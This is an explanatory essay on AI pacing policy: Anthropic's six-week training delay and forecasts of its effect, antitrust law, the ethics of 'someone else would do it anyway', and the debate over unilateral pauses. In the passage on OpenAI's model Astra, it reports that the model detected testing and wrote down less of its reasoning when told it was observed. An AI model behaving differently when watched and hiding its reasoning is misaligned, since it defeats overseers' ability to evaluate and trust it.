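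Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law that would require frontier labs to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. The law's four other rules would cover risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and controls on the pace of development.

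Few resources should shift to other developers, because Anthropic keeps its researchers and chips. It also still sells its existing models, so customers have no immediate reason to leave.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because competitors are so close. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he puts their lead over Chinese developers at six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase half of that lead. It would erase between 12% and 23% of the lead over Chinese developers. In a footnote, he concedes that the smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

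### Why forecasters expect only two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports his group's model estimate that the six-week delay makes dangerous AI arrive a median of two to three days later. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher, which would still be less than a tenth of the six weeks.

Lifland's calculation assumes that Anthropic continues its research and development while pretraining is delayed, which accounts for much of that loss. Researchers can keep testing better methods and use what they find in the January run. The new model would then start training later but be better than the one Anthropic would have begun training in November.

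A lab's delay also postpones a dangerous capability for the world only if that lab would have been the first to reach it. Suppose Anthropic recovers half of the six weeks, so that its model arrives three weeks late, and that it had an even chance of being first. The average delay for the world would then be at most about ten days, and less if a rival were close behind. A figure of two or three days implies that Anthropic recovers more of the time than Amodei admits, or that another lab is likely to arrive first or soon afterwards.

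Using a median rather than an average also matters. If another lab gets there first in more than half of the possible futures, the median delay is zero, even if Anthropic's decision causes a delay of several weeks in some of the others, which would raise the average.

In the same model, the 14-day wait looks more important if it lasts the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
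|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

A waiting period slows research more than a single delayed training run because it applies to every new model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do only as much as they could have done in seven days with the new one, so they lose a week. After four models, they have lost four weeks. But if Anthropic alone obeyed the rule, rivals would gain a week on it with each model, and it would eventually lose its place at the frontier.

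The estimate for the six weeks covers only dates. It leaves out whether the extra security and alignment work makes the model itself safer, which is Anthropic's stated purpose, and any effect on what rivals and lawmakers do. That effect could be large compared with three days. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait by only five percentage points, the expected delay from the law alone would be about three days, equal to the whole direct effect. Lifland himself sees value in practising the technique. A rival could also respond to the six-week delay by hurrying. Labs rarely publish their training schedules, so outsiders may not know for months which of them reacted, or how.

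Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay can erase a good part of Anthropic's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives, which is roughly what the replacement claim predicts. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is more than America's lead over China allows, so it would probably need an international agreement. The group doesn't conclude that slowing down is pointless.

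### Doubts about the delay

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. A company might delay a training run because its new computing clusters weren't ready or because it wanted to include a promising method, and then describe the delay as caution. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic could in principle check when the run begins and what the company had planned. Their findings would be much better evidence than an essay, but METR would have to publish them.

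Some of the work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because better security protects its trade secrets from competitors as well as keeping a dangerous model from criminals. The delay is therefore less of a sacrifice, though still just as useful.

Others suspect the timing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay in September, and it announced the delay 11 days after the sale. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that companies gain from making AI look powerful and dangerous, because investors and governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure. This complaint is more plausible about the September essay than about the November delay, because Anthropic had already sold the shares by 30 November and the announcement could not raise the price it received. The shares were up about 11% by early afternoon that day, so investors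 do not seem to have thought the delay would cost the company much.

### A joint slowdown and antitrust law

A slowdown that all the leading labs joined would avoid the problem of replacement, but it might also protect them from newer competitors. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks called Amodei's proposals an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company gets rules written to suit itself. Trump made an objection that is hard to reconcile with this one, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

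The charge of self-interest fits a general freeze better than it fits the waiting period. A freeze would keep every company in its current position, whereas a rule about significantly more capable models mainly holds back the leader. Amodei also opposes provisions that a company seeking protection would probably want. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

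Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a voluntary agreement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

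Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a lab whose model fails a safety test would stop work and tell the other labs, which would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to the scheme.

- If each lab decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is of this kind.
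- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.
- If the labs promise one another to stop, a court might condemn the agreement outright.

Labs would want commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties before they trusted one another to pause. Each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

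Arguing that the pause was for safety might not protect it from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation. Customers who claimed that a pause had cost them money could bring class actions, and antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

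Sacks was therefore right that a lab can slow down alone without anyone's permission, but labs may well need permission to slow down together. Even the White House could not fully protect them, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever federal officials decide. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

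The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry this year into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could use the inquiry to explain when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it outright. A statute would settle more, because if Congress required labs to stop at defined levels of danger, labs that stopped would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with one another. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but in June he thought it the least likely in the near term.

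## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Forecasters expected Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous AI by only a few days. Even if a company's abstention changed less than that, because rivals would do the same work just as soon and just as well, it would still be an open question whether the company would be morally permitted to do the work. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with examples about weapons, votes and chickens. Economists have since tested how people behave when someone else will probably do the harm anyway.

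### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the theory and Williams attacks it. Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. Utilitarianism is the main form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find a job, and his wife has to work to support them, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and the job will go to another young chemist who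 has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival's zeal worries him.

The older chemist argues that George's replacement would do more harm than George, which is a stronger claim than that someone else would take the job. Anthropic makes a similar argument about less careful developers. But George would reduce the harm by being less productive than his rival, whereas a frontier lab has to keep up with its rivals to have the influence it wants.

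A utilitarian would think it obvious that George should take the job, but Williams thinks this is wrong. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. If George refuses and the rival speeds up the research, they would hold George responsible for the result. Williams thinks this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. People build their lives around some of their commitments, and opposing these weapons could be one of George's. Utilitarianism requires him to set such a commitment aside whenever other people's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome. Williams argues that this cuts George off from his own convictions, and calls it an attack on his integrity.

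Consequentialists reply that George's refusal would be self-indulgent, because he would avoid taking part in the work while others suffered for it. Williams answers that this treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against his family's income, whereas George regards it as a sign that the work is wrong. Only someone who already accepts utilitarianism would see the reluctance as a mere feeling, so the charge of self-indulgence cannot persuade anyone else.

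Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. He gives no rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, which makes his argument less useful to anyone facing a real decision. A developer that believes its presence makes a catastrophe less likely will think it is in Jim's position, but unlike Jim, it doesn't know exactly what will happen if it refuses.

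### Which excuses Glover accepts

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation) examines the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Glover observes that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer, so a person who accepts the excuse for weapons research will struggle to reject it for anything else. Most people don't take it seriously in cases like hired killing, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists like himself.

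Glover begins with people who say their act makes only a small difference. Some are under an illusion of scale, because saving one person from starvation matters just as much when millions of others are still hungry. Others argue that the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to notice, and he answers them with a story about bandits.

Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to be noticed. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person's contribution counts even if it is too small to perceive on its own. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as causing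 a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle doesn't apply to all-or-nothing outcomes, such as an election, where a candidate who wins by 1,000 votes would also have won by 999. It also doesn't defeat the argument that someone else will do the same thing anyway, because if that is true, the total harm is the same whether or not a particular person takes part.

Glover rejects two common replies to that claim. One is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that this question has to describe the act fully. For the weapons scientist, the full question is what would happen if every chemist took such a job when an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, just as nothing changes when one chemist does so.

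The other reply appeals to fairness. If eight men are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the rest have to push harder, which is unfair to them. But someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, so Glover doesn't think it's unfair. Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) object that he has assumed his conclusion, because people who care about fairness think an act can be unfair without burdening anybody.

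Glover thinks the best reply is to look for side effects, which people tend to overlook.

- A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find more useful work. The person who takes it instead probably wasn't choosing work for its social value, so less is lost by occupying his time.
- Accepting makes the research a little more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Someone who refuses can also campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
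- A scientist who takes the job in order to slow the research down has to deceive his employer constantly. Glover doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives, and thinks the scientist may come to despise himself.
- One person's choice can affect what others choose, and their choices affect still more people. Glover calls this a spiral. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell.

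The replacement claim needs a premise about influence because one company's choice can start a spiral in which others follow. This can happen when a company joins in as well as when it abstains. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google and others to release chatbots, and on the day Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Altman did too.

Side effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking part. Glover imagines a scientist whom few people notice, with a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. In this case, which is close to George's, Glover thinks a consequentialist may have to accept the excuse. He also considers following Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it can lead them to the wrong decision, by making them care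 too much about their own virtue and too little about the people who suffer as a result.

He also answers Williams directly. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and can ignore the guilt without losing his integrity. That is true, but George has less reason than the atheist to dismiss what he feels, because he still believes that weapons research is wrong, while the atheist no longer believes that about missing church.

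Glover's last conclusion is that people who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, since others would use it carelessly. AI companies have instead made the excuse publicly. When a company says that stopping alone would be pointless, it gives its rivals another reason to expect it to carry on, which makes it slightly more likely that stopping alone would be pointless for them too.

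### Small chances of a large effect

Some acts seem to make no difference because their effects come in large steps. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher reorders only when he has sold 25 chickens, and then orders 25 more. Out of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect on the farm and one causes it to raise and kill another 25 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale.

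The size of the order doesn't change the expected harm of buying one chicken. With crates of 100, the chance that a purchase triggers an order falls to 1 in 100, but the order is for 100 chickens. The expected harm equals an equal share of the total, but Kagan doesn't calculate it by dividing the total among the buyers, as Glover does. He rejects that method because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act changed anything.

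The earlier calculation for five equal labs has the same form. The departing lab would probably not have come first, but the whole expected delay comes from the one in five chance that it would have.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks Kagan's calculation usually fails in practice, because people know more about real supply chains than the shopper in the example. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's method, a customer might assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one shirt on average. But sales never come close to 18,000. If the real chance is one in a million, the expected effect is 5,000/1,000,000, or a two-hundredth of a shirt.

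Budolfson thinks real markets have slack of this kind at every stage. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food. Ranchers who lease public land for grazing generally raise as many cattle as their permits allow, even when the price of beef changes slightly. If the slack is reliable, even a small amount means that one purchase has almost no chance of affecting production.

The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that this wouldn't reveal a conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for the group. If using up the slack would take more abstainers than anyone can recruit, a boycott by everyone willing would be as useless as a boycott by one person, so they would have no reason to abstain together either. If enough people are willing, the case for recruiting them is strong, even though none of them could do much alone.

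Kagan's method is right for someone who has no idea how close the next step is, but Budolfson's objection holds once they have some idea. Frontier labs are in between. There are so few of them that each matters more than a single shopper, but a close rival can absorb the effect of one lab abstaining. A lab that knows another company will finish an equivalent model next month can't claim a one in five chance of delaying the technology by years. It may still have a fair chance of changing a rival's policy or a law, since that doesn't depend on which lab finishes first.

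Budolfson also points out that judging buyers only by the difference they make has a strange result. If farmers raised and wasted so many more animals that no single purchase affected production, buying meat would count as harmless because the farmers had behaved worse. Similarly, George's excuse gets stronger as his rival becomes more ruthless.

### What people do when they are replaceable

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) tested how far people act on such reasoning. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. After watching a video of a mouse being gassed, 124 of them decided alone whether to take €10 and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let the mouse live. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. All members of a group chose at the same time between €10 and nothing, and if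 even one took the money, all eight mice died.

A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone. No group saved its mice, so at least one person in each of the 16 groups must have taken the money. People who thought their own choice was less likely to be decisive were more likely to take the money.

Whether a group member had a good excuse depends on how likely it was that the other seven would all refuse, because refusing saved eight mice if they did and none otherwise.

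| Chance that each other member refuses | Chance that all seven refuse | Mice saved by one more refusal, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 74% | 12% | about 1 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.06 |

Someone who trusts the others to refuse has more reason to refuse than a person deciding alone, who can save only one mouse. But if they expect half of the others to take the money, they have almost no reason to refuse, at least on a consequentialist view. The excuse can therefore be self-fulfilling, because people who expect others to use it have a reason to use it too.

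The experimenters repeated the test with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if nobody kept the money. Again, more people kept the money in groups than alone. In some groups, members chose one at a time, knowing what earlier members had chosen. The first to choose donated about as often as people deciding alone, but once anyone had kept the money and so ruled out the donation, hardly any later member gave up the €10. In a surprise second round, people in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone on average did not.

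People might have claimed to expect the worst of others only to justify themselves. To check this, the experimenters paid outsiders to predict the choices accurately. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) report in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, the published version of the study, that the outsiders' answers supported the conclusion that beliefs about being decisive were a main cause of the behaviour.

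An earlier mouse experiment, which Falk and Szech published in 2013, is weaker evidence about replacement, although people often cite it as proof that markets erode morals. One seller and one buyer bargained over money that both would receive if the seller's mouse died. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did. People deciding alone were substantially less willing to accept. In the two-person market, nobody else could make the deal if the seller refused, so replaceability can't explain why so many accepted. A buyer could turn to another seller only in the larger market, where the share who accepted was just four points higher, though prices fell much further.

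Many people refused in each condition. *Markets Tempt* quotes the 2013 paper's findings that 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one never traded, and that 27.1% of people deciding alone wouldn't let the mouse die even for €50.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) that people did not use the excuse of being replaceable when there was already a social norm that the selfish act was immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. If this also holds outside the laboratory, the excuse should be most tempting in a new industry, where people haven't yet agreed on what is unacceptable.

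These experiments can't settle whether the excuse is a good one. Glover could say that a group member who was sure the mice would die did nothing wrong by taking €10, while Williams could accept the same results and say that this person gave up a conviction because other people lacked it. The experiments do give a reason to distrust the excuse when people make it on their own behalf, since it tends to appear when there is money to be made. Companies can also announce a refusal and try to persuade others to join them, which the students couldn't do because they chose simultaneously or in a fixed order.

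### What the excuse leaves unanswered

"Someone else will do it anyway" is a claim about what difference one's own act makes. In George's case the claim is true because Williams wrote the story that way. But a company has to predict what its rivals will do, how soon and how carefully, and it has an interest in the answer.

Even a correct prediction that someone else would do it doesn't determine who is responsible. Suppose two gunmen are each ready to kill the same man, and each knows that the other will do it if he doesn't. If being replaceable removed responsibility, the one who fired would be innocent because the other would have fired, and nobody would be responsible for the murder. Williams argues that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Budolfson, who doubts that one person's buying chicken makes a difference, agrees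 that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much without one more attacker.

Consequentialists can accept part of this. Smart regards praise and blame as acts that have effects, so he could blame the gunman to deter others, whether or not the shot changed the outcome. People who think building dangerous AI is wrong regardless of what rivals do treat it like the assault. Most developers see it as a risky but useful business, in which consequences matter more.

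A separate question is what rule everyone in the same position should follow. If everyone in the mouse experiment had followed a rule of refusing, every mouse would have been saved, at a cost of €10 per person. Smart objects that it is "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. He points out that the choice is rarely between everyone obeying and nobody obeying, since some people will obey and others won't. This objection is strong when a person can't affect what the others do, as in the experiment, but much weaker when people can agree on a rule and enforce it, because they can then partly control what the others do. If George's government closed the laboratory, his rival would have no job to take, unless another country offered him one.

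## The dispute over whether one lab should stop alone

Supporters of a pause in AI development have long complained that their opponents attack a proposal they never made. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps explaining that the proposal is a mutual, enforceable agreement between America and China. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead if America paused alone, even after the supporter agrees that a unilateral pause wouldn't work.

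By autumn 2026, the proposal that one lab should stop alone had supporters. Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, and some campaigners wanted labs to stop whatever their rivals did. Alexander, who supports a global pause, argued against them in a post titled *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). His main critics share many of his fears about AI, so they argue with him about tactics and ethics, not about whether AI is dangerous.

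### Alexander's two plans

Alexander's definition of SURA covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning they take seriously the problem of making powerful AI reliably do what people want. Mowshowitz quotes this definition in his reply.

- Such companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Such employees should quit, even if they work on safety and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
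- Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to carry on.

He adds that SURA comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". A lab that stopped alone but planned to restart if nobody followed would therefore not fit the definition.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into Plan A, which covers any route to a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. The label "Plan A" comes from the forecasters of the *AI 2027* scenario, who later gave the name to their own hopeful proposal. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes that proposal.

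In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) breaks Plan C into steps. First, careful companies race to widen their lead over careless ones. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause, unless only one of them is left in front. They use the time to make one AI as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

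In this plan, a lead is useful only if the careful companies still have it when they reach the dangerous point. Suppose they are six months ahead. If they keep going until then, they can spend six months on safety with the most informative models yet built. If they stop now and never restart, a careless company catches up in six months and then reaches the dangerous point with nobody ahead of it. Stopping early therefore uses up the lead while models are weaker and researchers can learn less from them.

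According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander considers a global pause the best outcome but an unlikely one, and therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C. He thinks a global pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for verifying that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. SURA would have those same companies and people leave. Alexander also suspects that SURA would make a global pause less likely.

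Alexander hopes that under Plan C, researchers can use practical but imperfect methods to control models until the models can take over alignment research. The models' good behaviour may then start to reinforce itself. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the chance that a really good version of Plan C works at above 90%. He reached the second figure by assuming that a world with such a plan would face a little less than half the usual risk.

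Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. The way Alexander reached 90% somewhat supports Habryka's objection, because he adjusted a general impression of the risk without estimating how long the research would take or whether it could be finished within the lead.

### What SURA would have to achieve

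A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on such estimates. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. Without a pause, Plan C has a 75% chance of working. The overall chance of survival is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75%, or 79%. Suppose a campaign for individual labs to stop alone makes a global pause more likely but lowers Plan C's chance of working to 65%. To keep the overall chance of survival at 79%, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to 47%.

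| Chance that Plan C works | Chance of a global pause needed if SURA costs Plan C 10 points | Needed if it costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47% | 27% |
| 40% | 32% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% | 22% |

People who expect Plan C to fail have little to lose from a campaign that damages it. But the amount of damage matters at least as much as their pessimism. If SURA lowers Plan C's chances by only two percentage points, then even for the optimist, it needs to make a global pause only seven points more likely to be worthwhile. Alexander's critics mostly dispute the damage, and several also reject this kind of calculation.

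### Mowshowitz on the excuse and the margin

Mowshowitz starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. Alexander had compared working on frontier AI with using it, since a customer's money also helps the developer. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling because one person's use of a chatbot has a tiny economic effect compared with working on the next model. He sees the comparison as a version of the old excuse that someone else would do the evil thing anyway, which he says he fully rejects.

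He still accepts that a person may sometimes have to do something slightly evil because the benefits outweigh the harms, as long as they don't pretend it isn't evil. In Williams's example, he would let Jim shoot as long as Jim didn't say the shooting was fine. He thinks a deontologist, who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, would have to call the race evil, but he isn't a deontologist himself.

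Mowshowitz concedes a good deal on tactics. He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause may well not happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if every careful company and employee followed it, but nobody expects that. The practical question is whether it would help or harm Plan C if a few more people quit or one more lab came under pressure to stop, and he thinks the answer isn't obvious. He expects reasonable versions of these actions to help slightly, and he thinks most of the measures that Alexander assigns to one plan would help both.

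This is plausible for public alarm. A government that takes the danger seriously might negotiate a treaty, but it might also require safety tests or keep careless actors from obtaining stolen models, and either would help the companies carrying out Plan C. It is less plausible for the departure of a lab's best safety researchers, who would be hard to replace when the lab used its lead for safety work.

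Mowshowitz also thinks Alexander underestimates the ways Plan C could fail. The fixes might not work even if everyone applied them well. They might be workable, but the labs, judging by their present standards, might apply them badly. Or researchers might align the AI, and people might then use it in ways that still ended in disaster.

OpenAI's experience with its model Astra is evidence for his concern about standards. In the summer, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Around half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers said they could not judge Astra's safety, and that OpenAI released it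 anyway. The labs in Plan C would need to know when their AI was safe enough to release while a careless rival was about to overtake them, and they would have to guess if their tests were as inconclusive as Astra's.

### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander's target, SURA, is the weakest form of a lone pause, and that Alexander admits this late in his post. Irving defends a version that differs in three ways.

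The lab would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller capabilities experiments, but would resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. It would move the people who did that work to alignment and products rather than fire them or lose them to a rival. It would also write its own definition of the pause, because one company can fit the rules to its own teams and projects and start sooner, whereas an agreement between several companies would need rules that fit all of them. It would offer to work with other companies and with governments to adapt and strengthen the definition later.

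Much of Alexander's argument doesn't apply to this proposal. The lab keeps its staff, its chips and its income from existing models, so little is reallocated. It gives up a limited part of its lead and can still use the rest to carry out Plan C if no other lab follows. Like Irving's pause, Anthropic's six-week delay moved staff to safety work and had an end date, but Anthropic did not make its length depend on what rivals did.

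Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is easier to ask of a company than a pause. Although the company risks nothing until others move, it has to promise to act on evidence about what its rivals are doing and will do next. That evidence will be ambiguous, and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

One lab might hear that another has stopped its large training runs, but also hear rumours that it is still running hundreds of small experiments. The first lab would then have to decide whether that counted as a pause, and all its commercial incentives would favour deciding that it didn't. A lab that announces an unconditional stop doesn't have to settle that question first.

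When Irving's lab decides whether to resume training or stay paused, it must still judge whether the others have followed, on the same ambiguous evidence. But while the labs are unsure about each other, conditional promises leave all of them training, whereas under Irving's plan at least one has already paused and its rivals know it was willing to go first.

Letting a company define its own pause is convenient but risky. OpenAI itself decided when to start and end its summer pause, and it went ahead with the release despite the testers' doubts. An outside evaluator could at least report whether a lab had stopped the work it said it had stopped.

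A lab that pauses also risks losing its position, which some at Anthropic seem to consider essential to safety. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, titled a September piece *You can't do safety from second place*, according to the list of links in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). That title is stronger than Amodei's claim that the race to the top works less powerfully for a company behind the leader. If Amodei is right, losing first place because of a pause would reduce Anthropic's influence but not end it.

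### Buterin's charge that Plan C is a race for power

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his own teens, uses Alexander's earlier ideas to argue against Plan C. He compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's plan is thoughtful and regretful in tone, but Buterin thinks it makes the same argument as the post, which is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do.

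His objection depends on a distinction Alexander drew in the 2010s between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people, while honest debate is asymmetric because evidence and logic tend to favour whoever is right. Alexander argued then that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence. Buterin adds a form of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

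Plan C does badly by this standard. Any group that trusts itself more than it trusts its competitors can adopt it, including a Chinese lab that thinks American companies are reckless. If every such group did, they would create the race they all say they want to avoid. Good intentions don't help a lab win that race either, because winning depends on chips, money and talent.

Buterin attributes the plan to a change in the circles around the AI companies. He thinks people there used to look for arrangements that a large and varied coalition could accept, and now think as members of a small coalition. This claim about a social scene is hard to check, but his moral point doesn't depend on it.

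Alexander replied that he favours such bargains too, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply at length. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. He rejects the idea that when bargaining fails, people should press the better side, as they see it, to surrender, and he offers four comparisons.

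- He considers both main American parties bad but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and hand the election to the Republicans.
- War is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its suppliers to stop selling it weapons.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but thinks no country should disarm while its enemies stay armed.
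- He thinks Twitter is terrible but doesn't ask honest people to leave it, because then the dishonest would dominate it.

Ben Pace answers with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In another, a deadly, addictive social network is spreading, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. In the last, which nearly describes the AI case itself, a company that used to work on AI safety starts building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

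In Pace's examples, the better group creates the same kind of danger as the worse group, so its good intentions matter only if it can control what it makes. In Alexander's, Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine, and voting for the lesser evil doesn't bring about the greater one. Readers who think a careful lab could build superintelligence safely will find Alexander's comparisons closer, while those who expect it to kill everyone, whoever builds it, will prefer Pace's.

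The government in Pace's analogy also has a power that nobody in the actual dispute has, since it has already stopped the cartels and can arrest the citizens too. A campaigner who persuades one careful lab to stop hasn't stopped the others. Alexander's Ukraine analogy is more realistic in that respect, but surrender is a poor description of what Irving proposes, because a country that surrenders can't take its army back three months later.

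Plan C also has a practical weakness. Its central step is an agreement among several careful companies to pause, and antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an American statute on joint research, gives them only partial protection. The companies would probably need help from the government. If they could get that help at the critical moment, they might also get it sooner, and for more than a handful of companies.

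### Whether employees should leave

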